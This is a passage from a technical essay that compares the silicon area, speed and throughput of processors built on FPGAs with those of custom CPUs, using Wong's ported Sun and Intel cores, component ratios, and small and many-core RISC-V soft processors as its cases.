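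The areas of the two Intel cores are less certain than those of the SPARC cores. For the T1 and T2, Wong and colleagues counted each lookup table, memory block and DSP block in use and multiplied by its known area. The Intel reports gave each core's size only as a share of an FPGA, 85% for the Atom and roughly 300% for the Nehalem, so Wong and colleagues multiplied that share by the area of a whole Stratix III, 412 square millimetres. The Intel areas therefore include memory and DSP blocks that the cores may not have used. Soft logic makes up about 73% of a Stratix III's area. If the Intel cores used almost nothing else, their area ratios would be about 20 and 18 instead of 27 and 24.

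### Silicon for equal throughput

An FPGA running one of these designs needs 390 to 700 times the silicon area of the custom CPU core to do the same work per second. Kuon and Rose's averages for soft logic give a ratio of 119 to 161.

The FPGA version of the T1 core runs at 79 MHz and the custom version at 1,800 MHz, so matching one custom core takes 23 FPGA copies. Each copy uses 86,597 half-ALM tables, and the largest Stratix III has 270,000, so a chip holds at most three copies. Matching one custom core therefore takes about eight of the largest FPGAs. Sun's chip had eight such cores, and replacing them all would take about 61 FPGAs, not counting the cache the cores share.

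Wong (2019) later used an even simpler rule in a talk at Stanford, *A Superscalar Out-of-Order x86 Soft Processor for FPGA*. Under this rule, a processor on an FPGA has 20 times the area and 20 times the delay of the same processor on a custom chip, so its area-delay product is 400 times as large.

### Why the delay ratio is so high

The measured delay ratios of 18 to 26 are much higher than the 3 to 5 that Kuon and Rose found, mostly because Kuon and Rose compared FPGAs with standard-cell chips rather than custom ones. Wong and colleagues multiplied Kuon and Rose's ratio for the fastest FPGA parts, 3.0 to 3.5, by the factor of 3 to 8 that Chinnery and Keutzer had found between standard-cell and custom chips. This gives a range of 9 to 28, and the measured ratios lie in its upper part.

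The multiplication probably gives too high a delay ratio, though, because the FPGA versions kept the custom chips' pipelines. *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* also gives a lower typical factor of 2 to 5, which would predict a delay ratio of only 6 to 18. Something else probably contributed.

One possible explanation is that Sun and Intel did not design these processors for FPGAs. Their engineers chose structures that are efficient in custom silicon, some of which are very inefficient when built from lookup tables. The teams that moved the designs to FPGAs adapted some circuits, but with much less effort than had gone into the originals. Wong and colleagues thought this might inflate the ratios slightly. I expect the effect is larger, because Altera's Nios II, which was designed for FPGAs, runs at 250 MHz on the next process node, compared with 50 to 88 MHz for these cores, although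 it is also a far simpler processor.

Manufacturing also affects speed, because transistors that carry more current switch faster. At 1.0 volt, Intel's 65-nanometre transistors carried 1.1 milliamps per micrometre of width for one of the two transistor types and 0.66 for the other, while those of TSMC, Altera's manufacturer, carried 1.01 and 0.48. Intel could also raise the voltage to 1.2, which increased the current to 1.46 and 0.88. CPU makers allow their chips far more power than FPGA makers do, and some of the speed gap comes from using that extra power.

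The area ratio, by contrast, was lower, at 17 to 27 compared with Kuon and Rose's 35 for soft logic. Wong and colleagues say this is probably because CPU designers gave up area to gain speed. That made the custom cores larger, which lowers the ratio.

Much of this hand design has since disappeared. By 2013, Chinnery could cite AMD's Bobcat and Jaguar cores, each with more than a million cells, which software laid out in one piece around a few custom memories. If such a core is half as fast as the custom one, about Chinnery's limit, and equally large, the products in the table fall to about 200 to 350. The delay ratios of 18 to 26 therefore apply to hand-tuned CPUs and overstate the FPGA's penalty against a processor that software assembled from standard cells.

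### Ratios for the parts of a processor

Wong and colleagues then compared the processor's components individually. They built each kind of component on the Stratix III and compared it with custom circuits from the literature, since they lacked the expertise to design such circuits themselves. Published circuits are often record-setting, which probably raises some of the delay ratios.

| Part | Area ratio | Delay ratio |
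|---|---|---|
| Complete processor core | 17–27 | 18–26 |
| Single-port memory | 2–5 | 7–10 |
| Adder | 4.5–7.0 | 15–20 |
| Multiplier | 4.5–7.0 | 17–22 |
| Register file, 4 read and 2 write ports, in memory blocks | 12 | 9 |
| The same register file in flip-flops and lookup tables | 179 | 15 |
| Multiplexer | over 100 | 20–75 |
| Associative memory | 100–210 | 14 |
| Wiring | – | 9–20 |
| Pipeline register | – | 12–19 |
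| External memory | – | 1.3–1.5 |

The area ratio varies much more than the delay ratio. Where the FPGA has a hard block for a function, the area ratio is in single digits, but the delay ratio is often about the same as for a whole processor.

### Memories

Caches consist mostly of single-port memory, which handles one read or one write per cycle. An FPGA's memory blocks suit this well. The larger type of block on the Stratix III stores 244 kilobits per square millimetre, compared with 464 to 853 in the custom designs. About half of this density gap exists because every FPGA block has two ports, even if the design needs only one. The blocks run at 590 MHz and the custom memories at 4,200 to 5,600 MHz. Wong and colleagues had expected a smaller speed gap because little in a memory block is programmable. But custom designers can divide a memory access into more pipeline stages or use larger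 and faster cells, while FPGA users must use the blocks as built.

A register file holds the numbers a processor is working on. It is small, but several instructions may need to read and write it in the same cycle. Extra read ports are easy to add in an FPGA because the designer can store a second copy of the data in another block and read from both. With two read ports and one write port, the density ratio is only 2.8, because a custom memory also grows a good deal when it gains ports.

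Extra write ports are much harder to provide, because every copy must receive every write and each block can accept only a limited number at once. A designer can store the bits in flip-flops instead of memory blocks and use lookup tables to select among them, but for four reads and two writes this takes 179 times the area of the custom version. A better method lowers the ratio to 12 by giving each write port its own set of blocks and adding a small table that records which set holds the newest value of each word. The ratio is higher for smaller register files, because they leave most of each block empty. Wong and colleagues found a ratio of 23 in 2011 for a register file with a quarter of the capacity.

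In associative memory, also called content-addressable memory, the processor supplies a value and the memory compares it with all its entries at once to find where that value is stored. Processors use it to translate memory addresses and to track which instructions are waiting for a result. On a custom chip, each cell needs 9 to 11 transistors, compared with 6 for ordinary memory. The FPGA has no hard block for associative memory, so each bit sits in a flip-flop surrounded by programmable logic. This arrangement holds about 0.8 kilobits per square millimetre, compared with 76 and 167 in two custom designs.

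Most of that waste comes from storing the data rather than searching it. Ordinary memory built from flip-flops on the same FPGA reaches 0.76 kilobits per square millimetre, almost the same as the searchable memory. Designers can save some area by using a memory block addressed by the searched value, where each stored word marks the matching entries. This is 2.4 times denser, but it is too slow for a structure that changes every cycle, because a write takes two cycles, one to erase the old entry and one to add the new one. The block also doubles in size with each extra bit in the searched value.

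### Arithmetic and multiplexers

Multipliers in DSP blocks have a low area ratio but usually a high delay ratio. IBM's 54-bit multiplier, scaled to 65 nanometres, takes 0.41 nanoseconds from start to finish, while the FPGA takes 8.8 nanoseconds. A multiplication of that width takes more area than one DSP block, so part of it probably has to pass through soft logic. The delay ratio is 3.4 against an Intel 16-bit multiplier that seems to have been a low-power design. IBM's designs also have three or four pipeline stages, while the FPGA has two. The extra stages let them start new multiplications more often, so the gap in throughput can be wider than the gap in delay.

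Adders follow the same pattern. The FPGA's built-in carry circuits keep the area ratio between 4.5 and 7, but they pass the carry from one bit to the next. A fast custom adder works out carries for groups of bits in parallel, so its delay grows much more slowly with width. The Stratix III could add 32-bit numbers at 593 MHz, while the custom adders in the comparison reached 9,000 and 12,000 MHz. An FPGA user can build a parallel adder in soft logic, but it is bigger and usually slower than one that uses the built-in carry circuits.

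FPGAs have no comparable dedicated circuits for multiplexers. In custom silicon, a small multiplexer can be a handful of transistors that act as switches. In an FPGA it takes up a lookup table, along with its memory cells and the routing around it. Wong and colleagues found little published data on custom multiplexers, so they estimated the area indirectly, using the fact that an ALM is a custom circuit consisting mostly of multiplexers. They built the multiplexers of one ALM out of the FPGA's own soft logic, which took 52 ALMs. This copy left out the original's global routing, and half of an FPGA's area is routing, so they doubled the figure to 104. They also left out the configuration memory, so the true ratio is higher.

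The delay estimates for multiplexers are rougher. A two-input multiplexer takes 2.8 picoseconds in custom silicon, according to a simple electrical model, and 210 in the FPGA, a ratio of 74. But nobody uses such a multiplexer alone, and the software can often merge it into a lookup table that the design needs anyway. A Pentium 4 shifter, a real circuit made mostly of small multiplexers, was 20 times slower in the FPGA.

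### Registers, wires and external memory

Pipeline registers separate the stages of a processor and store each stage's results at the clock tick. Each one adds 436 picoseconds of delay on the Stratix III FPGA, compared with 23 to 35 picoseconds in custom chips. On the FPGA, they take almost no extra area, because every lookup table comes with at least one register and most designs run out of lookup tables before registers.

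The baseline matters a great deal for this part. Chinnery gives the time lost per stage in multiples of the delay of one inverter driving four others: 2.5 for a custom chip, 4.9 for an excellent ASIC and 10 for a typical one. In the same units the FPGA's register costs about 34. That is 14 times the custom figure but only 3.4 times that of a typical ASIC, close to the speed ratio Kuon and Rose found for whole circuits. (Chinnery's figures include clock errors that the FPGA measurement may not fully capture, so the match may be partly luck.)

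The speed penalty for programmable wiring shrinks with distance. Over 100 micrometres, the FPGA's wires have about 9 times the delay of custom ones, and over a centimetre only about twice. But the same circuit takes up 23 times the area on an FPGA, on average, so distances within it grow by the square root of 23, or 4.8. Allowing for this, the delay ratio is 20 for short connections and 9 for long ones. Wong and colleagues found that crowded routing made little difference when they compared the slowest connections in a T1 and a Nios II with connections of the same length on an empty chip.

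External memory is nearly as fast for an FPGA as for a CPU because both use the same commodity parts. A read takes 85 nanoseconds from the FPGA and 55 to 65 from a CPU. The clock ratio therefore overstates the difference in performance on programs that often wait for memory. Suppose one instruction in a hundred has to go to external memory and all others take one cycle. A 1,600 MHz processor then loses 96 cycles on each such access and averages 1.2 nanoseconds per instruction. At 88 MHz, the FPGA loses 7 or 8 cycles and averages 12.2 nanoseconds, which makes it 10 times slower, rather than the 18 times suggested by the clock ratio. The gap would narrow less for the T1 and T2, since they switch threads to avoid waiting.

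### Pipeline depth

More pipeline stages allow a faster clock, but each adds the delay of another register. Wong and colleagues used an earlier result that the best number of stages is proportional to √(tₚ/tₒ), where tₚ is the total delay of the processor's logic and tₒ is the delay of one register. On an FPGA, tₚ is about 22 times as long as in custom silicon, and tₒ is about 15 times as long. A processor should therefore have about 20% more stages on an FPGA, since √(22/15) ≈ 1.2.

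Real soft processors nevertheless have short pipelines. Wong and colleagues explain that these processors are simple and have little logic to divide into stages. Extra stages also make programs take more cycles. *Wildcat* (2025) describes three small processors with pipelines of different depths, all using the open RISC-V instruction set. All three lose two cycles on a taken branch, but only the four- and five-stage versions also lose one when an instruction needs a value that the previous one has just loaded.

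A 20% change in pipeline depth recovers little of a 22-fold gap. The area ratios are more useful to designers. Memory blocks have low ratios, so a soft processor can have larger caches, but it should avoid caches that search many entries at once. Multiplexers have high ratios, and so does the bypass network, which carries a result straight to the next instruction that needs it. Adders and multipliers have much lower ratios, so duplicating one can be better than sharing it through multiplexers.

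### Out-of-order execution

An out-of-order processor looks ahead in the program and executes any instruction whose inputs are ready. It needs associative memory to track waiting instructions, as well as many multiplexers, and these are the two worst parts in the table. The Nehalem, the only out-of-order design of the four, still has an area ratio of 24, in the middle of the range, although engineers expected these parts to make such processors do very badly on FPGAs.

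Wong and colleagues suggest that the structures with high area ratios take up little of the chip. Associative memory uses a lot of power, so CPU designers already keep it small. If it filled 2% of a custom core, an area ratio of 150 would add just 3 to the ratio for the whole core. The hardware for reordering instructions takes up about 45% of the lookup tables in the FPGA Nehalem, but much of it is ordinary memory and logic. One processor with a rough area figure is thin evidence, but it is enough to show that out-of-order designs need not be disproportionately large.

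A processor's organisation still affects how efficiently an FPGA can implement it. In Intel's designs from the Pentium Pro to the Nehalem, the associative memory holds the values that waiting instructions will use. Other CPUs, including the Pentium 4 and Sandy Bridge, keep all values in one large register file and use the associative memory only to track which are ready. This moves most of the bits out of associative memory, the kind FPGAs implement least efficiently, and into a kind they implement much better. Wong and colleagues recommended the second arrangement, and Wong later built an out-of-order soft processor for his 2017 thesis.

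### A RISC-V core at 20 and 7 nanometres

*Pipeline-Stage—Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations of a RISC-V Processor* (Darvishi, 2025) compares the same five-stage, 32-bit processor on a radiation-tolerant 20-nanometre AMD FPGA and in 7-nanometre standard cells, using identical source code tuned for neither. Over 30 random placements, the FPGA version reached 472 to 510 MHz, with a mean of 493. The ASIC reached 1.85 GHz for a typical chip and 1.63 GHz for a slow one. The mean FPGA clock is 3.8 times slower than the typical ASIC's and 3.3 times slower than the slow one's, in line with Kuon and Rose and far below the 18 to 26 times.

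In both versions, the slowest path ran from the stage that does the arithmetic to the one that accesses memory. It took 1.96 nanoseconds in the FPGA's best placement and 0.54 in the typical ASIC. Darvishi also split the delay by cause, in percentages. The times below are approximate because they come from applying those percentages to these two paths.

| Cause of delay | FPGA, share | FPGA, time | ASIC, share | ASIC, time |
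|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 62–74% | 1.2–1.5 ns | 20–35% | 0.11–0.19 ns |
| Logic | 26–38% | 0.5–0.7 ns | 55–65% | 0.30–0.35 ns |
| Clock | 4–7% | 0.08–0.14 ns | 10–12% | 0.05–0.06 ns |

Logic is only about twice as slow in the FPGA as in the custom chip, even though the custom chip uses a much newer process. Routing is about nine times slower and accounts for most of the gap in speed. This also explains why a different random placement of the same design could change the clock speed by 8%.

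The overall ratio is hard to interpret because the nodes differ. Going from 20 to 7 nanometres takes two or three node steps, depending on which intermediate nodes one counts. If each step made gates 23% faster, as Intel's step from 65 to 45 did, the newer process would account for a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. Dividing out that factor would leave a ratio of 2.0 to 2.5, well below the 3.4 that Kuon and Rose measured at equal nodes.

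That is suspiciously low, and the ASIC's speed may be part of the reason. Chinnery lists an ARM A9 that reached 3.1 GHz at 28 nanometres, so 1.85 GHz is slow for a 7-nanometre chip, even allowing for the A9's eight pipeline stages. The FPGA's speed is also odd, because a simpler circuit without a full pipeline reached only 425 MHz on a 20-nanometre FPGA in Darvishi's other 2025 comparison. He gives no areas or power for the processor, so we can't calculate an area-delay product to compare with those of the four CPUs.

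*Wildcat* has the opposite mismatch, because it compares its processors on two FPGA families with the same processors in 130-nanometre standard cells, a much older technology than the FPGAs use, which makes the FPGAs look better. The ASIC software also had a target of only 50 MHz, because it would not finish if a design missed its target. The clock speeds are useful for comparing the three pipelines with each other, but not for measuring the FPGA penalty.

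## Processors designed for FPGAs, singly and in arrays

The FPGA versions of Sun's and Intel's CPUs need 390 to 700 times as much silicon as the originals for the same throughput. An engineer who designs a processor for the FPGA from the start can leave out the parts that soft logic implements worst. Figures in Wong's doctoral thesis suggest that such a processor needs perhaps 25 to 36 times the silicon of an Intel core on integer programs. Most of that improvement comes from building a simpler processor rather than from a smaller penalty on each circuit. A single soft processor is also slow. The best in the thesis is about 3 times slower than the small ARM core inside a low-cost FPGA, and nearly 50 times slower than a fast desktop CPU from 2013.

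### A small core on Agilex 5

FPGA makers supply soft processors. Altera has replaced Nios II with Nios V, and AMD has replaced MicroBlaze with MicroBlaze V; both new families use the RISC-V instruction set. Langhammer, Pasca and Baeckler (2026), in *Minimum RISC-V*, report that most such cores use 1,000 to 2,000 lookup tables, and that a five-stage core commonly runs at around 300 MHz, well below what the chip allows. Even a minimal MicroBlaze V uses 823 to 1,765 lookup tables, depending on its options.

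Langhammer and colleagues, who work at Altera, designed a smaller and faster core for the company's mid-range Agilex 5. The 32-bit RISC-V processor has eight pipeline stages and takes up 447 ALMs, of which 250 do arithmetic and logic. It runs at 658 MHz in the fastest speed grade and 511 MHz in the slowest. The extra pipeline stages need almost no additional logic because the designers put them where the FPGA already has registers, such as at the inputs and outputs of its memory blocks. A five-stage version was larger, at 493 ALMs, and reached only 428 MHz.

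The core is small mostly because of what it leaves out. It has no bypass network and no circuit that makes an instruction wait until its inputs are ready, so software must insert up to four instructions that do nothing (NOPs) between an instruction and the one that needs its result. The core also omits the instructions that support an operating system, and it can read and write memory only in whole 32-bit words.

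### Cutting the core down to one program

Langhammer and colleagues then generated a version of the core for each program. They compiled the program with an ordinary RISC-V compiler and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to insert the NOPs and correct the branch addresses. They split every instruction into separate fields for its register numbers, constants and shift distance, plus one bit for each kind of instruction, which can stretch a 32-bit instruction to more than 100 bits. They then deleted every bit that the program never needs, which typically left 50 bits or more.

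The FPGA's memory blocks store these wide instructions already decoded, which removes the need for a decoder of about 100 ALMs. Many inputs to the arithmetic unit are now always zero, and the synthesis software removes the logic that depended on them.

The main example is Quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it around one of its values and then sorting each part in the same way. The compiled program has 55 instructions of only nine kinds: a load, a store, two additions, a shift, a conditional branch, two jumps and one that loads a constant. Removing the parts of the arithmetic unit that these instructions don't use shrinks it from 250 ALMs to about 85. The whole core shrinks to 170 ALMs and runs at 775 MHz, or 178 ALMs at 784 MHz with a slightly different synthesis setting.

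The remaining processor is specialized for Quicksort. It could not run a program that needs a bitwise AND, because it no longer has a circuit for one. Even a program that used the same nine kinds of instruction might need a constant whose bits have been removed. To change the program, the user generally has to produce a new instruction format and compile the FPGA design again. That is acceptable in a motor controller, but a general-purpose computer needs the 447-ALM core.

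### Quicksort on four soft processors

Langhammer and colleagues compiled two of Altera's processors for the same FPGA. Nios II/f is the performance version of the older Nios II family. Nios V/c is Altera's smallest RISC-V core and takes several cycles per instruction. The table gives the results for a pseudo-random list of 200 numbers. CPI is the average number of clock cycles per instruction, not counting NOPs as instructions.

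| Processor | ALMs | Clock | Instructions | CPI | Time | Million instructions per second | ALMs × time, last row = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nios II/f | 1,006 | 445 MHz | 21,471 | 1.68 | 81 µs | 265 | 3.4 |
| Nios V/c | 336 | 675 MHz | 27,311 | 6.84 | 276 µs | 99 | 3.9 |
| Five-stage core, cut down | 207 | 478 MHz | 25,273 | 2.85 | 151 µs | 168 | 1.3 |
| Eight-stage core, cut down | 170 | 784 MHz | 25,273 | 4.38 | 141 µs | 179 | 1.0 |

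The time is the number of instructions multiplied by CPI and divided by the clock speed. For Nios II/f that is 21,471 × 1.68 / 445 MHz = 81 microseconds. The eight-stage core has a 76% faster clock but takes 74% longer, because it spends only 23% of its 110,607 cycles on instructions from the program. NOPs take up half of them, and branches waste the other 28%. (The last row combines the area of one version of the core with the clock speed of the other, which flatters it by 1% to 5%.)

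However, the cut-down core does 3.4 times as much work per ALM as Nios II/f. Nearly all of this advantage comes from tailoring the core to one program. The general eight-stage core has the same pipeline timing, so it should need the same 110,607 cycles, which would take 168 microseconds at 658 MHz. Because it uses 447 ALMs, it would score 3.1 in the last column, barely better than Nios II/f.

Quicksort is a hard test for a core like this because its loops are short and each step depends on the one before. Langhammer and colleagues counted 1.96 cycles per instruction on a 256-point Fourier transform, using the same pipeline with a multiplier added.

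### A soft processor that runs an operating system

A typical program needs more than a few hundred instructions and a few kilobytes of data. For his thesis, Wong compared processors on SPECint2000, a suite of larger integer programs that includes a compiler and a file compressor. The hard ARM Cortex-A9 in Altera's Cyclone V FPGA, running at 800 MHz, was about 6 times as fast as a Nios II/f at 245 MHz. If Nios II/f did the same work per cycle at the 445 MHz it reaches on Agilex 5, the A9 would still be 3.4 times as fast. This estimate favors Nios II/f, which would lose more cycles waiting for memory at the higher clock speed. It also compares a new FPGA with an old ARM core, and the ARM cores in Agilex 5 are several generations newer.

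Some of the gap has little to do with soft logic. On the Cyclone V, a read from external memory took 390 nanoseconds on the Nios II/f and about 130 on the A9, even though both used the same memory chips and hard controller. The soft processor's requests had to cross a slow bridge to reach the controller. Wong concluded that a better design could match the memory delay of a low-cost PC.

Wong also designed a much more ambitious soft processor. It executes x86 instructions out of order, up to two per cycle, and is complete enough to boot most 32-bit operating systems unmodified. On Stratix IV it is projected to take up about 28,700 ALMs, including its caches, and run at 200 MHz. Wong built circuits for most of the parts, but not for branch prediction or for the unit that completes instructions in order. He took the clock speed from the memory system, which was the slowest part, and estimated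 the work per cycle with a detailed simulation. The processor has no floating-point unit, and emulating one in software is so slow that a program becomes impractical if even 1% of its instructions are floating-point.

| Processor | Type | Node | Clock | SPECint2000 speed, Wong's design = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Atom, ported | soft | 65 nm | 50 MHz | 0.15 |
| Nios II/f | soft | 40 nm | 245 MHz | 0.45 |
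| Wong's design | soft | 40 nm | 200 MHz | 1 |
| ARM Cortex-A9 | hard | 28 nm | 800 MHz | 2.8 |
| Intel Atom | hard | 45 nm | 1,600 MHz | 4.9 |
| Intel Nehalem | hard | 45 nm | 3,200 MHz | 28.6 |
| Intel Haswell | hard | 22 nm | 4,300 MHz | 48.7 |

Wong's design is almost 7 times as fast as the Atom that Intel's engineers ported to an FPGA, though the port's score is rough because it assumes that the port does as much per cycle as the hard chip. Wong's design is also much smaller than the port. Judging by the size of a Stratix III, one ALM occupies about 0.0022 square millimetres at 65 nanometres, so the design's 28,700 ALMs would occupy about 64 square millimetres. The custom Atom core occupies 12.8 and the Nehalem 51.

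These areas and the speeds in the table give an approximate area-delay product, which measures the silicon needed for equal throughput. Wong's design is 5 times larger and 4.9 times slower than the hard Atom, so it needs about 25 times the silicon. It is only 1.25 times larger than the Nehalem but 28.6 times slower, so it needs about 36 times the silicon. The ported Atom needed 700 times the silicon.

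These low figures should be treated with care, because both Intel cores contain floating-point and vector units that Wong's design lacks and SPECint2000 hardly uses. A fast CPU also uses a lot of silicon for small gains in single-thread speed, which gives it relatively low throughput for its area. On the other hand, Wong's area includes a 256-kilobyte second-level cache, and the areas of the Intel cores do not.

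The penalty looks much larger when the same design is compared on an FPGA and in custom silicon. Wong simulated his processor with the memory delay it would have at 4 GHz, a plausible speed for custom silicon. Programs took 1.7 times as many cycles, so a clock 20 times faster would make them run about 12 times faster. With his rule-of-thumb area ratio of 20, the area-delay product is about 240. Designing a processor for an FPGA therefore makes it better suited to the FPGA, but each of its circuits still has most of the usual penalty.

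For work that can run in parallel, Wong's larger soft processor is a poor use of an FPGA. It is 2.2 times as fast as Nios II/f but takes up 6.5 times the area, so 6.5 copies of Nios II/f would do about 2.9 times as much work in the same space. This disadvantage shrinks when each processor needs its own memory controller and connections. Nios II/f makes up only a third of the roughly 13,000 ALMs in a minimal computer, so replacing it with Wong's design makes the whole system 2.9 times as large.

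### Open RISC-V cores

Several open RISC-V processors can also run Linux. *A Comparative Survey of Open-Source Application-Class RISC-V Processor Implementations* (Dörflinger, Albers and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them on a Xilinx UltraScale+ FPGA and in a 22-nanometre ASIC process. Rocket, CVA6, SHAKTI and the out-of-order BOOM all have 64-bit datapaths. All four also exist as custom chips, with clock speeds of 1.5 GHz for Rocket and 1.3 GHz for CVA6.

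The survey by Dörflinger and colleagues also shows that a soft processor's benchmark results can easily depend more on its connections to the rest of the system than on its own logic. CVA6 lost 68% to 83% of its benchmark performance when they built the system with one popular design framework instead of another. The slower framework had to translate between two bus protocols to reach memory.

A simpler core does not always make the system faster either. *JuxtaPiton* (2018) compared a Sun OpenSPARC T1 core with a PicoRV32 in the same kind of tile on a Xilinx Kintex-7. The PicoRV32 used about a thirtieth as many lookup tables, but it raised the tile's clock only from 109 to 114 MHz.

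### Wider datapaths and deeper pipelines

An engineer who wants a more capable soft processor can widen its datapath from 32 to 64 bits, which lets programs address more than 4 gigabytes of memory, or divide its pipeline into more stages. In *RV-IM100*, Kang (2026) measured the effects of both changes by building ten versions of one RISC-V processor, all without caches, on a Xilinx Artix-7, a 28-nanometre FPGA. The four versions below are those at the ends of the range, and all have hardware for multiplication and division. CoreMark is a small integer benchmark whose tasks include sorting lists and multiplying matrices.

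| Version | Clock | CoreMark runs per second | CoreMark per MHz | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, 5 stages | 43 MHz | 117 | 2.72 | 3,755 |
| 32-bit, 8 stages | 126 MHz | 200 | 1.60 | 2,750 |
| 64-bit, 5 stages | 38 MHz | 91 | 2.40 | 8,078 |
| 64-bit, 8 stages | 101 MHz | 153 | 1.53 | 6,755 |

Going from five stages to eight nearly tripled the clock speed of the 32-bit version but increased the work it completed per second by only 71%, because it did 41% less work per cycle. With more stages, the processor throws away more work when it mispredicts a branch. In the eight-stage version, an instruction also has to wait a cycle if it needs the previous instruction's result.

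When Kang added a seventh stage to the 64-bit processor, the clock rose from 45 to 56 MHz, but the speed on Dhrystone, an older integer benchmark, fell by 11%. The new stage is at the front of the pipeline, where it doubles the time needed to refill after a wrong guess.

Kang made twelve other changes when adding the eighth stage, mostly to prepare signals earlier or use them later. On the 64-bit processor, these changes produced most of the speedup. They took the seven-stage version from 56 to about 88 MHz, and the eighth stage raised that to 101 MHz. Wiring accounted for 11.1 of the 16.1 nanoseconds on the original slowest path, and much of that delay was in the bypass network, which Langhammer and colleagues left out.

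The 64-bit version of Kang's eight-stage processor uses 2.5 times as many lookup tables and 5 times as many DSP blocks as the 32-bit version, and it runs CoreMark more slowly. It therefore does less than a third as much work per lookup table. The increase in size is larger than necessary because the 64-bit arithmetic unit contains separate 32-bit and 64-bit circuits. Jan Gray, an independent engineer, placed the logic of his cores by hand and needed only 400 lookup tables for a 64-bit core, compared with 320 for a 32-bit one.

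BOOM can be compared with Kang's processor on the same benchmark and at the same node, 28 nanometres. According to Dörflinger and colleagues, the BOOM chip scores 3.77 CoreMark per MHz and was meant to run at up to 1 GHz, which would make it 19 times as fast as Kang's best version. Even SHAKTI's 180-nanometre chip, many generations behind the Artix-7, is 7 times as fast as that version on Dhrystone. These ratios reflect differences in processor design as well as the difference between FPGAs and custom chips, since BOOM is far more elaborate and Kang's clock speeds are low for an FPGA.

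His pipeline takes a fairly ordinary number of cycles per instruction. In *BASIC_RV32s*, Kang and Choi (2025) measured 1.61 for the pipeline's five-stage ancestor on Dhrystone, close to what Nios II/f needed on Quicksort.

### Sixteen threads on one core

A deep pipeline wastes cycles because each instruction in a program tends to depend on the result of the previous one. Interleaving instructions from different programs avoids this, because they don't depend on each other's results. *Boosting the efficiency of RISC-V cores* (Ben Abdelhamid, 2024) describes a core called BRISKI that holds 16 threads and takes an instruction from a different thread each cycle. By a thread's next turn, its previous instruction has finished and any branch has been resolved, so the core needs no NOPs, branch prediction or bypass network.

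BRISKI uses fewer than 800 lookup tables on a Xilinx VU9P, a large data-centre FPGA, and runs at more than 650 MHz. At one instruction per cycle, that is 650 million instructions a second, 2.5 times Nios II/f's rate on Quicksort. A later design by Ben Abdelhamid and others varies the number of threads to match the pipeline and reaches 737 MHz, according to Langhammer and colleagues.

The arrangement also suits the FPGA's memory. A RISC-V thread has 32 registers, and the type of memory block BRISKI uses holds 512 words, so the registers of 16 threads fill it exactly. The core by Langhammer and colleagues runs a single thread, which leaves fifteen-sixteenths of each register block empty.

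This helps only if there are 16 threads to run at once. Each thread on its own executes about 41 million instructions a second, less than a sixth of the rate of Nios II/f.

### Arrays of a thousand cores

The largest arrays come from Gray and from Ben Abdelhamid. The GRVI core in Gray's *GRVI Phalanx* (2016) is a 32-bit RISC-V processor of 320 lookup tables. Gray made it that small by having neighbouring cores share circuits that a program uses only occasionally, such as the shifter and multiplier. Eight cores and a shared memory form a cluster, and a network carries messages between clusters. The design has no caches. Gray scaled it up to the VU9P in a second *GRVI Phalanx* paper in 2017, then moved it to the VU37P, a similar FPGA with fast memory in the same package, in *2GRVI Phalanx* in 2019.

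| Array | FPGA | Cores | Clock | Peak, billion instructions per second | Power | Fullest memory | Lookup tables used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRVI, 2016 | KU040 | 400 | 250 MHz | 100 | 13 W | 100% | 73% |
| GRVI, 2017 | VU9P | 1,680 | 250 MHz | 420 | 31–40 W | 88% | 67% |
| GRVI, 2019 | VU37P | 1,776 | 300 MHz | 533 | 109 W (estimate) | 93% | – |
| 2GRVI (64-bit), 2019 | VU37P | 1,332 | 300 MHz | 400 | – | 93% | – |
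| SPARKLE (BRISKI cores), 2024 | VU9P | 1,024 | 400 MHz | 410 | – | 97% | about 67% |

The peak assumes one instruction per core in every cycle. Gray expected the three-stage GRVI core to average 1.6 cycles per instruction, which would reduce 420 billion instructions a second to about 260 billion. Loads in a cluster take five cycles, so the true figure may be lower. SPARKLE should stay closer to its peak, because it can run other threads while one waits. Langhammer and colleagues complain that neither project published results for an application program, so these arrays have no measured throughput.

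Filling the chip also slows the clock. A GRVI core runs at 375 MHz alone and at 250 MHz in the array, and a BRISKI core drops from 650 MHz to 400 MHz. Langhammer and colleagues lost less speed when they confined each cut-down core to a small rectangle and stacked five of them, which ran at 724 MHz. But five cores are far fewer than a thousand, and these had no network between them.

A Haswell core at 4.3 GHz executed about 10 billion x86 instructions a second on a set of small programs that Wong ran. If the 2017 array really delivered 260 billion, it would match about 26 such cores. That would be a respectable result for one FPGA, but it holds only for 32-bit integer work that splits into 1,680 parts, each with a program of at most 8 kilobytes. A processor optimised for single-thread speed is also a weak benchmark for such work. The proper comparison would be a custom chip full of equally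 simple cores, but neither Gray nor Ben Abdelhamid built one.

Access to external memory is another limit. Gray thought memory bandwidth was perhaps the least competitive aspect of his 2017 design, because the FPGA cards of the time had only four ordinary memory channels, which provided far less bandwidth than an inexpensive GPU had. The memory inside the VU37P's package can supply 460 gigabytes a second. The 2019 array, when only partly tuned, wrote 130 gigabytes a second while reading over 100.

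Less carefully planned arrays leave most of the chip unused. Langhammer and colleagues cite a system of 36 RISC-V cores that used 395,000 of 1,186,000 lookup tables, which they call a logic efficiency of 33%. The published layout shows large unused areas, most of which the design could not reach. Each core, with its share of the rest of the system, took about 11,000 tables, roughly 23 times as many as the 480 or so for a GRVI core and its share of a cluster. The cores were more capable than GRVI, but by a smaller factor than the difference in size.

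At the other extreme, Tom's Hardware's *6,000 RISC-V Cores on a Xilinx FPGA Break the CoreScore World Record* describes a chip that holds 6,000 copies of a core named SERV and uses 98.5% of its lookup tables and all of its block memory. SERV is bit-serial, meaning it handles one bit of a number at a time. Adding two 32-bit numbers therefore takes at least 32 cycles, and all 6,000 cores together do no more per cycle than about 190 ordinary ones.

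### Memory runs out before logic

In every array in the table with both figures, memory is fuller than logic. The reason is clear from the core by Langhammer and colleagues. After specialisation, it needs about six memory blocks: two for instructions, two for registers and two for data. Agilex 5 has about 140 ALMs for each block. Suppose a chip has 1,000 memory blocks and 140,000 ALMs:

- The memory has room for 1,000 / 6 = 166 cores.
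- The logic has room for 140,000 / 170 = 823 cores.

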